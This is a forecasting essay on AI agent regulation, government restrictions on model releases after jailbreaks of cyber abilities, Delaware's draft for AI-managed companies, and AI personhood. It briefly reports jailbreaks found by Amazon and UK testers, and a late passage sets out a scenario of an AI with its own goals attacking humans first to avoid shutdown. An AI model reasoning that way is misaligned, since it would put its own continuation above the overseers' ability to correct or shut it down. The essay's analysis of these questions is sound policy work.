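Singapore's framework of 22 January is the earliest of the three main examples. IMDA, the country's regulator for digital industries, published an updated version by 20 May. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the update drew on comments from more than 60 organisations and added a discussion of the risks of many agents interacting. It also includes advice on agents from outside suppliers and case studies of organisations that had applied the framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Four months is very quick for a revision, but the framework is voluntary and didn't need a legislature's vote.

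Readers can easily mistake such guidance for law. Kroehl (2026) writes in *Trust Without Trusting* that Singapore's framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, but compliance is voluntary. Anyone who used that sentence to settle a question about compulsory identification would get the wrong answer.

The American government has so far concentrated on standards. On 17 February, its AI evaluation centre, CAISI, launched an initiative on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry should lead the writing of standards, programmers should maintain open protocols, and researchers should work on agents' security and identity. The initiative imposes no duties, but later laws may draw on its identity work, as Nevada's legislature did when it adopted the card networks' security standard.

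China's plans go furthest. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that on 8 May the country's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan a national registration platform that would give each agent a digital ID.

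The guidelines promote agents as well as restrict them. The authorities approved 19 uses and encouraged public bodies to buy agents. In August 2025, China also set a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and other smart devices by 2027, according to Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*.

The guidelines are titled "Implementation Opinions", and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* treats them as a policy framework, although City News Service's headline calls them "regulations". Chinese ministries use such documents to set out their plans, and usually follow them with more detailed rules. A forecaster should count filing and recall as planned until a regulator publishes a measure with a start date and a penalty.

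### General rules that reach agents

California's AB 316 is binding and has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law does not single out agents, but it affects them more than most software because a company is most tempted to blame the AI when it acted without anybody's approval. Private plaintiffs enforce the law through lawsuits, so no official has to. It would not count as state oversight under a strict definition that requires a public authority to act.

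Public authorities enforce the EU's AI Act, but the Act has no separate category for agents. The duties it imposes depend largely on what a system does, so an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that buys shirts normally isn't. Kroehl notes that the articles on human oversight (Article 14) and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) apply to agents in high-risk fields. The oversight requirement will be awkward for agents because their main attraction is that they work for hours on their own.

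The act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026. Under the original timetable, duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring would start the same day, and those for AI inside products that already need safety approval would start a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the two high-risk start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

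The first of those postponements is 16 months, which is long enough to change the answer to many questions about when companies must comply.

| Measure | Date | Written for agents? | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's framework | 22 January 2026, updated 20 May | Yes | No |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Yes | No |
| China's Implementation Opinions | 8 May 2026 | Yes | Binding duties planned for high-risk sectors |
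| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes, through lawsuits |
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | No | Yes |

Older laws also apply to agents. Hadfield notes that the EU's data protection regulation, in effect since May 2018, already required organisations that make automated decisions about people to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Inside Global Tech reports that the French data protection authority has published a note on how data protection applies to agents. Guidance like this often comes well before a new statute, because the regulator only has to explain a law it already enforces.

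### An early test of a 2030 forecast

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median superforecaster agreed. This is the best available forecast of a stronger kind of oversight, and it fits a constant yearly rate of 0.17. The question covers AI systems in general, but restricting a leading model also affects the agents that run on it.

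Around the time the survey closed on 10 June, the American government made three relevant moves within about a month.

The first came on 2 June, while the survey was still open, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Less than two weeks earlier, he had called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due (The Washington Times, 2026). Officials had disagreed about how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be. An earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

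The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets the maximum at 30 days before the model's release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. Agencies had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

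On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It continued to offer Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, only to trusted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it suspended access for everyone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government acted after Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

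By then OpenAI had a similar problem. Two White House offices asked it to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

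CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that British government testers found general-purpose jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities "within hours". OpenAI says it dealt with these before releasing the model to the public on 9 July, the date of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### Whether the restrictions counted

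The institute did not count the Anthropic directive because the models were already out. Fable 5 clearly was, although it had been released only three days earlier. Mythos 5 is more debatable because Anthropic had never released it to the general public. But the directive cut off existing users rather than stopping a planned public launch, so the ruling looks right for both models.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. The government acted before the public release and for security reasons, and the public waited 13 days longer than the preview customers, but the government did not compel OpenAI to delay. OpenAI wrote that it began with a limited preview at the government's request, and it contrasted its own voluntary position with Anthropic's. When journalists reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or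 granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

| | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | Cyber abilities | Cyber abilities |
| Before the public release? | No | Yes |
| Legally binding? | Yes | No, according to both the company and the White House |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |

Each case therefore lacks something the other has. The institute's summary of its criterion refers to a "directive" that restricts a release. On a strict reading, the request does not count, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused it. The institute wrote that it would monitor the news about GPT-5.6.

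OpenAI may have cooperated partly because refusing would have been risky. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could in effect take a leading model off the market. The Wharton researcher Jonathan Iwry told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar directive can't be the whole explanation.

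If the request counts, the event happened about two weeks after the survey closed, roughly four years earlier than the median expert forecast. Otherwise, the question is still open. A survey about agents would also have to specify whether an order against a model counts as an order against the agents that run on it, since no directive in this episode named an agent.

### Why experts gave early and late dates

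Experts who expected an early restriction gave two main reasons. The first was that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. The second was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the experts considered them the earliest plausible trigger.

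The act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so its request would count as an order, unlike the White House's request to OpenAI. But Article 93 seems better suited to models already on the market. If the Commission used it to recall one, the panel's question would stay open for the same reason as after the June directive. The Commission may also start a dialogue with the developer before making a request, and if the developer gave in then, there would be no order to count.

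Experts who expected the restriction to come late saw companies' own restraint as a substitute for it. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology rather than whether a developer may publish it.

The summer's events showed that the early group was right to expect a quick government response to stronger cyber abilities. But the response largely took the form the late group expected, since the only binding measure applied to models already in use, and the only measure before a release relied on the company's cooperation. A forecaster should therefore expect more government involvement in releases than the 2030 median suggests, but not necessarily more events that satisfy the panel's question.

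Experts who answered the survey in May could not have known that the signed order would disclaim compulsory licensing, and none of them knew about the directive of 12 June. Asking them the same question again would show how much these events changed their minds.

### Executive action and legislation

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models more than five years later. Forecasters should use separate rates for agency restrictions and legislation.

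Executive action is quick because officials use powers that a legislature granted earlier, often for another purpose, such as export controls. The order of 2 June left these powers in place. It states only that its own section on advanced models does not authorise compulsory licensing, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority. A forecaster who took the order as a promise that the government would not restrict models would have been wrong ten days later, when the Commerce Department issued its directive.

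Executive action can also end quickly. The June directive lasted 18 days. President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about the largest models they trained and share safety test results, lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. The next president could also revoke the current order after taking office in January 2029.

Statutes take longer to pass, but repealing one requires another vote. They also need time to take effect, so an agency given the power in late 2028 to block releases might not use it before 2030.

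The informal system and a statute can affect each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more consistent process after their experiences in June. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' objections that an informal system has no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials can favour one company over another. Companies therefore have a reason to support a statute. But if the informal system works well enough, Congress may see less need to replace it. The letter that ended Anthropic's case reportedly committed the company to cooperate on future releases, so officials now have a way to get what they want without a new law.

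### Registering agents

A register of agents is a plausible next step for legislation, and Hadfield has set out how one could work. The idea grew out of a July 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national register of the most advanced models. Under that proposal, developers would tell the government a model's size, its training data, the safety tests they had run and what they knew about its risks. They would not have to pass any test, and the information would stay confidential.

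The register of agents would be public, because its main users would be people who needed to sue. A legislature would first decide who is liable for an agent's actions, such as the user or the developer of the underlying model. Each agent would then have a lasting, traceable identity linked to that person or company, with an address for legal papers. Companies already register like this, so a supplier with a complaint doesn't have to track down the shareholders.

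As with the register of models, businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and an authority could block the agent by revoking its registration. A registration law that worked this way would reach two rungs of the oversight ladder at once, the duty to register and the power to block.

In the case of the unwanted $30 shirt, the retailer would have checked the agent's registration before accepting the order, so it would know which company or person was responsible for the agent. The retailer would still need something like a signed mandate to confirm that the customer had authorised the purchase, because the register would not show this.

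A law would also need to define what counts as one agent. A company can start a thousand copies of the same program and delete them within hours, so it would be difficult to give each copy a lasting identity. If the user is the accountable party, a public register could also reveal which private individuals run which agents. Both problems would be smaller if the law required companies to register the agent products they offer and left them to keep private records of individual copies and customers. If a first statute passes, it will probably take this simpler form.

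China is the most likely country to open the first national register. It already registers algorithms and chatbots, and three government bodies have endorsed the plan for agents. The Chinese authorities want a register so that the state can trace agents, whereas Hadfield mainly wants one so that private parties can find a defendant.

### Estimates for each route

The estimates below count from early December 2026. The June directive is the only clear American case of binding executive action of this kind since President Trump took office in January 2025. One case in a little under two years gives a rate of about 0.53 a year. But that directive came after the release. Before a release, the government can get much of what it wants by asking, so suppose only one binding order in four would come early enough to meet the panel's criterion. That lowers the rate to about 0.13 a year, which gives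 a 24% chance of a qualifying order before 2029.

That result depends heavily on the one-in-four assumption, which is a judgement. The chance would be 42% if half of binding orders came before a release, and 10% if only one in ten did. British and European action could add a little to each figure. At a rate of 0.13, the median date is spring 2032, about two years later than the panel's. The difference reflects how readily OpenAI agreed to the request, but a rate based on one case is too weak to show the panel was wrong.

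It makes more sense to estimate the chance of a federal statute for each two-year Congress. Congress passed no AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but the leading developers now want binding rules and the White House wants a national standard. The next Congress therefore seems to have a 35% chance of putting binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose a broad power to block releases, so such a law might have a one-in-five chance of letting an agency block a release by its own order. The chance that the next Congress creates a blocking power is then 7%.

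There is perhaps a 50% chance that a state legislator introduces a serious bill by 2028 to require companies to register agents. If that happens, the chance that at least one state passes such a bill in time might be 20%. This is somewhat higher than the 12% success rate of a typical state AI bill because several states could try. Together, these estimates give a 10% chance of a state registration law. A federal law that overrode state AI laws would lower that chance.

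| Event | Route | Before 2029 | Before 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer confirms that it has again delayed or limited a release at the US government's request | Voluntary | 85% | 95% |
| The US, UK or EU issues a binding order that restricts an initial public release on safety grounds | Executive | 24% | 55% |
| Congress puts binding duties on developers of the most capable models | Statute | 35% | 73% |
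| Congress lets an agency block a release by its own order | Statute | 7% | 20% |
| A US state requires companies to register AI agents | Statute | 10% | 27% |
| China's national register of agents opens | Executive | 65% | 85% |

The later figures for the three American statutes are based on the same chance in each of three two-year periods. They are probably too low if agents cause more harm as more people use them. The figures for voluntary delays and for China's register are direct judgements. The figure for voluntary delays is high because officials and developers now have a working precedent, and the figure for the register allows for the chance that the plan is delayed or changed.

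The most informative new evidence on executive action would be a developer refusing a government request. As long as developers agree to these requests, nobody learns whether the government would compel them before a release. If it responded to a refusal with an order, the event the panel was forecasting would have happened. If it let the release go ahead, the estimated one-in-four chance of a binding order would look too high. For registration, the first thing to look for is a bill with a named sponsor, a definition of a single agent, and a penalty for businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

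## Building a timeline for formal legal recognition

People could use a register of agents to find out whom to sue, but it would give the agents no rights. Legislators have two different reasons to go further. One is convenience. The law treats Toyota as a person so that a supplier can sue one company instead of thousands of shareholders, and this doesn't depend on whether Toyota can feel anything. The other is concern for the being itself. Cruelty laws protect dogs because dogs can suffer, even though they can't sign contracts or go to court.

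The two routes need separate estimated dates because they depend on different conditions. The convenience route needs companies that want to sell AI-run businesses and a state that wants the fees. The welfare route depends on whether voters, legislators and judges believe that software can suffer. Some events could speed up one route and slow the other. For example, if people came to believe that AI agents suffer, support for protecting them would grow, but business owners would have less reason to want a manager with claims of its own.

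### The company in Delaware's draft

The most advanced proposal on the convenience route is the June 2026 draft for the Delaware General Assembly, which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member. The draft's definition allows the member to be a person or an entity, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported, but only entities can enter the sandbox, and individuals do not count as entities. During the trial, an individual who wanted an AIC would first have to set up an ordinary Delaware company to own it.

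The agent runs the business within a purpose that the owner files with the state, which can be any lawful purpose except banking. The agent can decide to pay profits to the owner, but it must document every action in a signed record. If the company loses its manager, the owner has to take over and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

Many legal claims, such as fraud, depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. The draft presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A supplier alleging deceit would therefore not first have to prove what happened inside a neural network.

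The main attraction for owners is limited liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC would resemble any limited liability company in this respect. The owner would not be liable for the agent's acts if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for allowing business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

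It is unclear how much this shield would protect the owner. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 (an invented figure), and an AIC with $300,000 in assets and no debts causes $5 million of damage. Under ordinary limited liability, the victims could collect only the $300,000. But the draft also obliges the owner to add whatever money the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. On a literal reading, the owner would have to put in more than $4.8 million. Another clause protects the owner from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to reconcile the two. TechSpot reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous. His criticism is much stronger if the duty to add money turns out to be weak.

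A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would decide who could enter the sandbox. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency that administers a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply. Each applicant would have to swear that it could shut its agent down, and each test could last at most 24 months. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court.

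The trial would be narrower than some headlines suggest. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, so it again excludes individuals. The agent Luna's shop in San Francisco sells to the public, so on a literal reading it could not operate in Delaware's sandbox. Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear all disputes over sandbox transactions, so its docket is the first place to look for a judgment involving an AI-run company.

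The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of all members of each house, because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC and Delaware's constitution sets that threshold for new taxes. That means 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators, compared with 21 and 11 for most bills. Some Republicans may vote for it. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) quotes the minority whips of both chambers in support of a sandbox, but they spoke almost a year before the date on this draft, which includes liability rules.

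### How a four-month delay cost a year

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 23 July 2025 | Delaware announces that the governor has signed the resolution |
| January 2026 | Draft legislation is due |
| 2 June 2026 | Date on the draft |
| 30 June 2026 | Legislative session ends |
| 26 October 2026 | A congressional committee chairman questions the plan |
| 19 November 2026 | The bill is still a draft that nobody has introduced |
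| January 2027 | Next session begins |

The draft was about four months late, counting from the end of January 2026. The drafters had 192 days and took 314, or 64% longer than planned. That is a fairly ordinary overrun, but it left only four weeks of the session. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027. A draft that arrived on time could have gone through the 2026 session, so the four-month delay postponed the earliest realistic introduction by a year. When a legislature sits for only half the year, a forecaster should check whether a delay pushes a bill past the end of the session.

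The congressional questions came from James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. He asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complained of a "lack of transparency". That complaint has some basis because, as Quinn points out, many of the records that companies submit under the draft would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

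The letter probably changes the date very little. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. Comer will then lose the committee chair. Some Democrats may share the concern about liability, but they would be investigating a plan from a governor of their own party.

The plan's promoters have their own interests in it. Stan notes that the public case for it came from Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Delaware Secretary of State who would run the scheme, and John Nay, who founded and runs Norm Ai, a firm that is building it. Patibanda-Sanchez has also pointed to the fees. Companies already pay Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. At $1,000 each, 20,000 AICs would add 1% to that, and a supervised trial is likely to attract far fewer. The money is mainly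 a reason to make the law permanent if the trial goes well, which Patibanda-Sanchez says is the aim.

### Whether existing company law already allows it

AI-run companies may not need a new statute. Several states have no clear rule against a company run entirely by an AI agent, according to a 2023 *Science* essay that Nay co-wrote and recalls in a Fortune commentary (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

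The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had already described one way to do this. A person forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a particular program's output. The person then withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. If state law lets the company continue, the program controls an entity that can own property, make contracts and sue.

The last step is the weakest, because many states dissolve an LLC that stays without members for long, and a judge who found the arrangement absurd might look for a reason to reject it. Patibanda-Sanchez has also been more cautious than the commentary suggests. Government Technology reported that she told Delaware's AI commission an agent probably could not start an LLC, because the state's rules contain various "human touches". Starting a company is different from running one, so the two statements can both be true. But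 a business that relied on existing law would be taking a considerable risk.

If the argument from existing law is right, a court might have to rule on an AI-run company before any legislature has authorised one. A forecasting question that requires an express statute would not count that ruling. The argument also slightly weakens the case for passing one, although most owners would probably still want the certainty a statute would give.

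### When experts expect digital minds

The best evidence on the welfare route is a survey of 67 experts from February and March 2025. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked how likely it was that, by various dates, somebody would have created a "digital mind", meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told respondents to count only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

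These medians imply a hazard rate that falls from about 0.029 a year in the 2030s to 0.018 in the 2040s and 0.007 after that. A falling rate makes sense because the median respondent saw a 10% chance that digital minds are impossible in principle, and many thought a catastrophe might come first. One argument was that if digital minds haven't arrived once the known obstacles are gone, the remaining obstacles must be hard.

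The answers also depended heavily on who was asked.

| Group | Respondents | Median chance of a digital mind by 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% |

The seven forecasters' median is less than a third of the AI experts' figure, though seven is too small a sample to be conclusive. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

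The survey also asked how society would respond to digital minds ten years after the first one was created, assuming it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. About 50 of the 67 respondents answered these questions. The median respondent expected 60% of citizens to believe that digital minds existed, 50% to support basic protection from harm, and 30% to support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of respondents expected a majority to support civil rights. The median estimate was a 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics.

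None of these figures is the probability that a law will pass. The 50% and 30% are expected shares of public opinion, which can't be read as probabilities any more than shares of panelists' votes can. They are also conditional on a digital mind existing. There is only about a 15% chance that digital minds arrive by 2040 and their rights become a top political issue within ten years (the 40% chance of arrival multiplied by the 37.5%). Even then, the issue could be contentious because legislatures were passing bans.

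Public sympathy can also last a long time without changing the law. One respondent compared digital minds to farm animals, whose conditions people condemn while still buying the meat. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, was not a person who could challenge her confinement, although few people doubt that elephants suffer.

Legal recognition could also come before any digital mind exists, if enough voters become attached to systems that merely seem to feel. Legislators can't observe experience directly, so they will respond to what people believe. The median respondent thought it 70% likely that a sizable number of digital minds would demand civil rights for themselves, but developers could train their systems not to make such demands.

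### Laws against AI personhood

At least three states have already legislated in the opposite direction, and Ohio's legislature has been considering a broader bill.

| State | Year | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes the same things from the legal definition of "person" |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and much else |
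| Ohio (HB 469) | Introduced 2025 | Would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and bar them from owning property or managing companies |

The lists in the three enacted laws suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers and animals as about software. Those laws do not restrict AI managers, but Ohio's bill would block both routes in that state. It would also hold owners and developers responsible for harm their systems cause. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December 2026, but a sponsor could reintroduce it in January.

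A ban on legal personhood for AI constrains judges most, since they could no longer recognise an AI as a person without a new statute. A later legislature can still repeal the ban or add an exception for AI-run companies.

### Electronic persons and an artificial inventor

Europe considered giving AI systems legal personality for convenience, then abandoned the idea. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the possibility of making robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. The European Commission did not take it up, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems have no legal personality.

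The EU solved part of the liability problem by revising its product liability rules to treat software as a product, so an injured consumer can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The objection about robots' abilities has weakened a good deal since 2018, but the new rules reduce the need for electronic personhood.

The DABUS cases tested what courts would do without new legislation. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Thaler argued only that an inventor need not be human, and did not ask for DABUS to become a legal person.

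South Africa granted a patent in July 2021, but its patent office does not check whether applications meet the substantive requirements. An Australian judge also ruled for Thaler that month, but an appeal court reversed the decision in April 2022. The American federal appeals court for patents rejected the claim in August 2022, and Britain's Supreme Court did so in December 2023. Both courts held that their country's patent statute requires an inventor to be a natural person.

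These cases suggest that judges will leave the matter to legislatures. Litigation is also slow. Thaler filed the British applications in late 2018, and the final ruling came about five years later. At that pace, a case on AI personhood that began in 2027 might not end until 2032. A first ruling may also be overturned, as the Australian one was in less than nine months.

### The arguments that could move legislators

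The objection with the most immediate political force concerns liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to escape responsibility for what those persons did. If an agent with no assets is the only party liable for a $5 million loss, the victims get nothing. Requiring agents to have enough capital or insurance would answer much of this objection, and Delaware's draft attempts a capital requirement. Supporters of the AIC argue instead, according to TechSpot, that a legal identity would make an agent's actions traceable and give victims somebody to sue.

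Copying is a harder problem, and it mainly affects the welfare route. Most rights are based on the assumption that new persons arrive slowly. Delaware has about a million residents, and a developer could start a million copies of one agent in a day. If each copy could vote, the developer could outvote the state's residents, and if each could claim public support, the copies could exhaust the state's budget. A legislature could avoid this by granting protection from cruelty without votes or benefits, but it would still have to decide whether a thousand identical copies were one being or a thousand. The survey left the same question open because its designers could not find a suitable rule for counting digital minds.

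Some arguments for recognition are precautionary. If there is a real chance that AI systems can suffer, waiting for proof could mean mistreating enormous numbers of them. A narrow cruelty law might impose only a small burden by comparison. But several of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out that protecting AI systems could conflict with controlling them, since monitoring and shutdown might harm a digital mind. Delaware's draft makes the ability to shut an agent down a condition of entry. A state that adopted both a cruelty law and this condition would have to explain when shutting an agent down was lawful.

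Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different precautionary case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), and it doesn't depend on whether AI feels anything. They argue that a future AI that has its own goals and expects humans to shut it down has little to lose by attacking first. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have something to gain from peace.

Suppose an AI's attack has a 20% chance of success and success is worth 100 to the AI, so attacking is worth 20 on average. If the alternative is shutdown, worth 0, the AI attacks. If it can trade and keep earnings worth 30, it does better by cooperating. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion reverses if the AI becomes strong enough to win 40% of the time, which owning property could help it do. This argument for AI property rights will probably persuade few legislators in the next decade, because they would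 have to give rights to the systems they fear most.

### Why the debate moves in bursts

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues suggest why interest in legal personhood for AI rises and falls. The debate widens towards broad rights when people are optimistic about the technology and narrows to limited legal capacities when they are sceptical. The result also depends on whether lawyers see personhood as a single status or as a bundle of rights that a legislature can grant separately. Novelli and colleagues think that courts are unlikely to recognise AI as a person without explicit legislation, and that AI systems would first have to take part in society for a sustained period.

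A forecaster who uses a constant hazard rate shouldn't raise it merely because more people are writing about robot rights. The burst of interest around 2017 led to a parliamentary resolution and several gimmicks, but no AI became a legal person. The present burst has produced a detailed company statute.

### Estimates for each route

For AI-managed companies, the steps in Delaware now provide better evidence than the average of past company forms. There is perhaps an 85% chance that a legislator introduces the bill by mid-2028, a 40% chance that it then becomes law in the legislature that starts in January, and, if it passes, an 85% chance that the state begins accepting companies before 2029. Multiplying these gives 29%, and the chance that another state acts in time raises the total to about 31%.

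The 40% is a judgement, set at more than three times the success rate of an ordinary state AI bill because the governor and the Secretary of State want this one. It would be higher without the three-fifths requirement and the dispute over liability. If Delaware has not acted by 2029, the forecast uses a rate of 0.06 a year, slightly above the 0.05 from past cases. This brings the total probability to 55% before 2036 and puts the median date in spring 2034, compared with late 2040 from past cases alone.

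The chance of a law that protects AI systems for their own sake depends on whether AI welfare becomes a major political issue by the early 2030s, which has perhaps a 12% chance of happening. If it does, there is a 35% chance that at least one US state passes such a law before 2036. If it doesn't, the chance is about 2%. Weighting the two cases by their likelihood gives 6%. This is far below the 22% that Metaculus forecasters gave in 2024 for AI gaining legal rights or protection from abuse before 2035, although their question covered a wider range of events.

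| Event in the United States | Route | Before 2029 | Before 2036 | Before 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state starts accepting companies with an AI manager | Convenience | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| A court enters judgment in a case to which such a company is a party | Convenience | 2% | 22% | 55% |
| A state passes a law protecting AI systems from mistreatment for their own sake | Welfare | Under 1% | 6% | 25% |
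| An AI system itself becomes a legal person | Either | Under 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Another state passes a law denying AI personhood | Opposition | 80% | 98% | 99% |

The 2036 judgment figure assumes a 40% chance of a court case if a scheme opens, since a small trial restricted to business customers may produce few lawsuits. The 2050 figures are direct judgments, and the 75% allows for the possibility that Congress bans AI-managed companies altogether. Three state bans in five years give a rate of 0.6 a year, which implies a 70% chance of another before 2029. Recent proposals in Ohio and Kentucky raise that to 80%.

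An AI system could become a legal person if a state dropped the human owner from a successful AIC law, or if a legislature decided that an AI deserved standing of its own. Either would probably require years of experience with something more limited. The table lists no median date for this event because its probability before 2050 is only 10%, whereas the small Metaculus group's median for the even more demanding "natural person" question was October 2050.

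## Scoring a timeline

Many of the dates in the last three sections are in the 2030s or later, so nobody can check them yet. The dates of some shorter-term forecasts about AI law have already passed, and the methods for scoring those forecasts can also provide early evidence about the longer-term ones.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the event didn't happen, the score is 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

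The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event didn't happen, a forecast of 80% scores −ln(0.2), or 1.61, and a forecast of 30% scores −ln(0.7), or 0.36.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating their real probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *f*. The Brier score they should expect is

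*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at *f* = *p*.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a platform used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, so that lower scores were better. Someone who believed the chance was 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 30% but 0.30 for saying 0%, so they would do better by giving a more extreme forecast than they believed.

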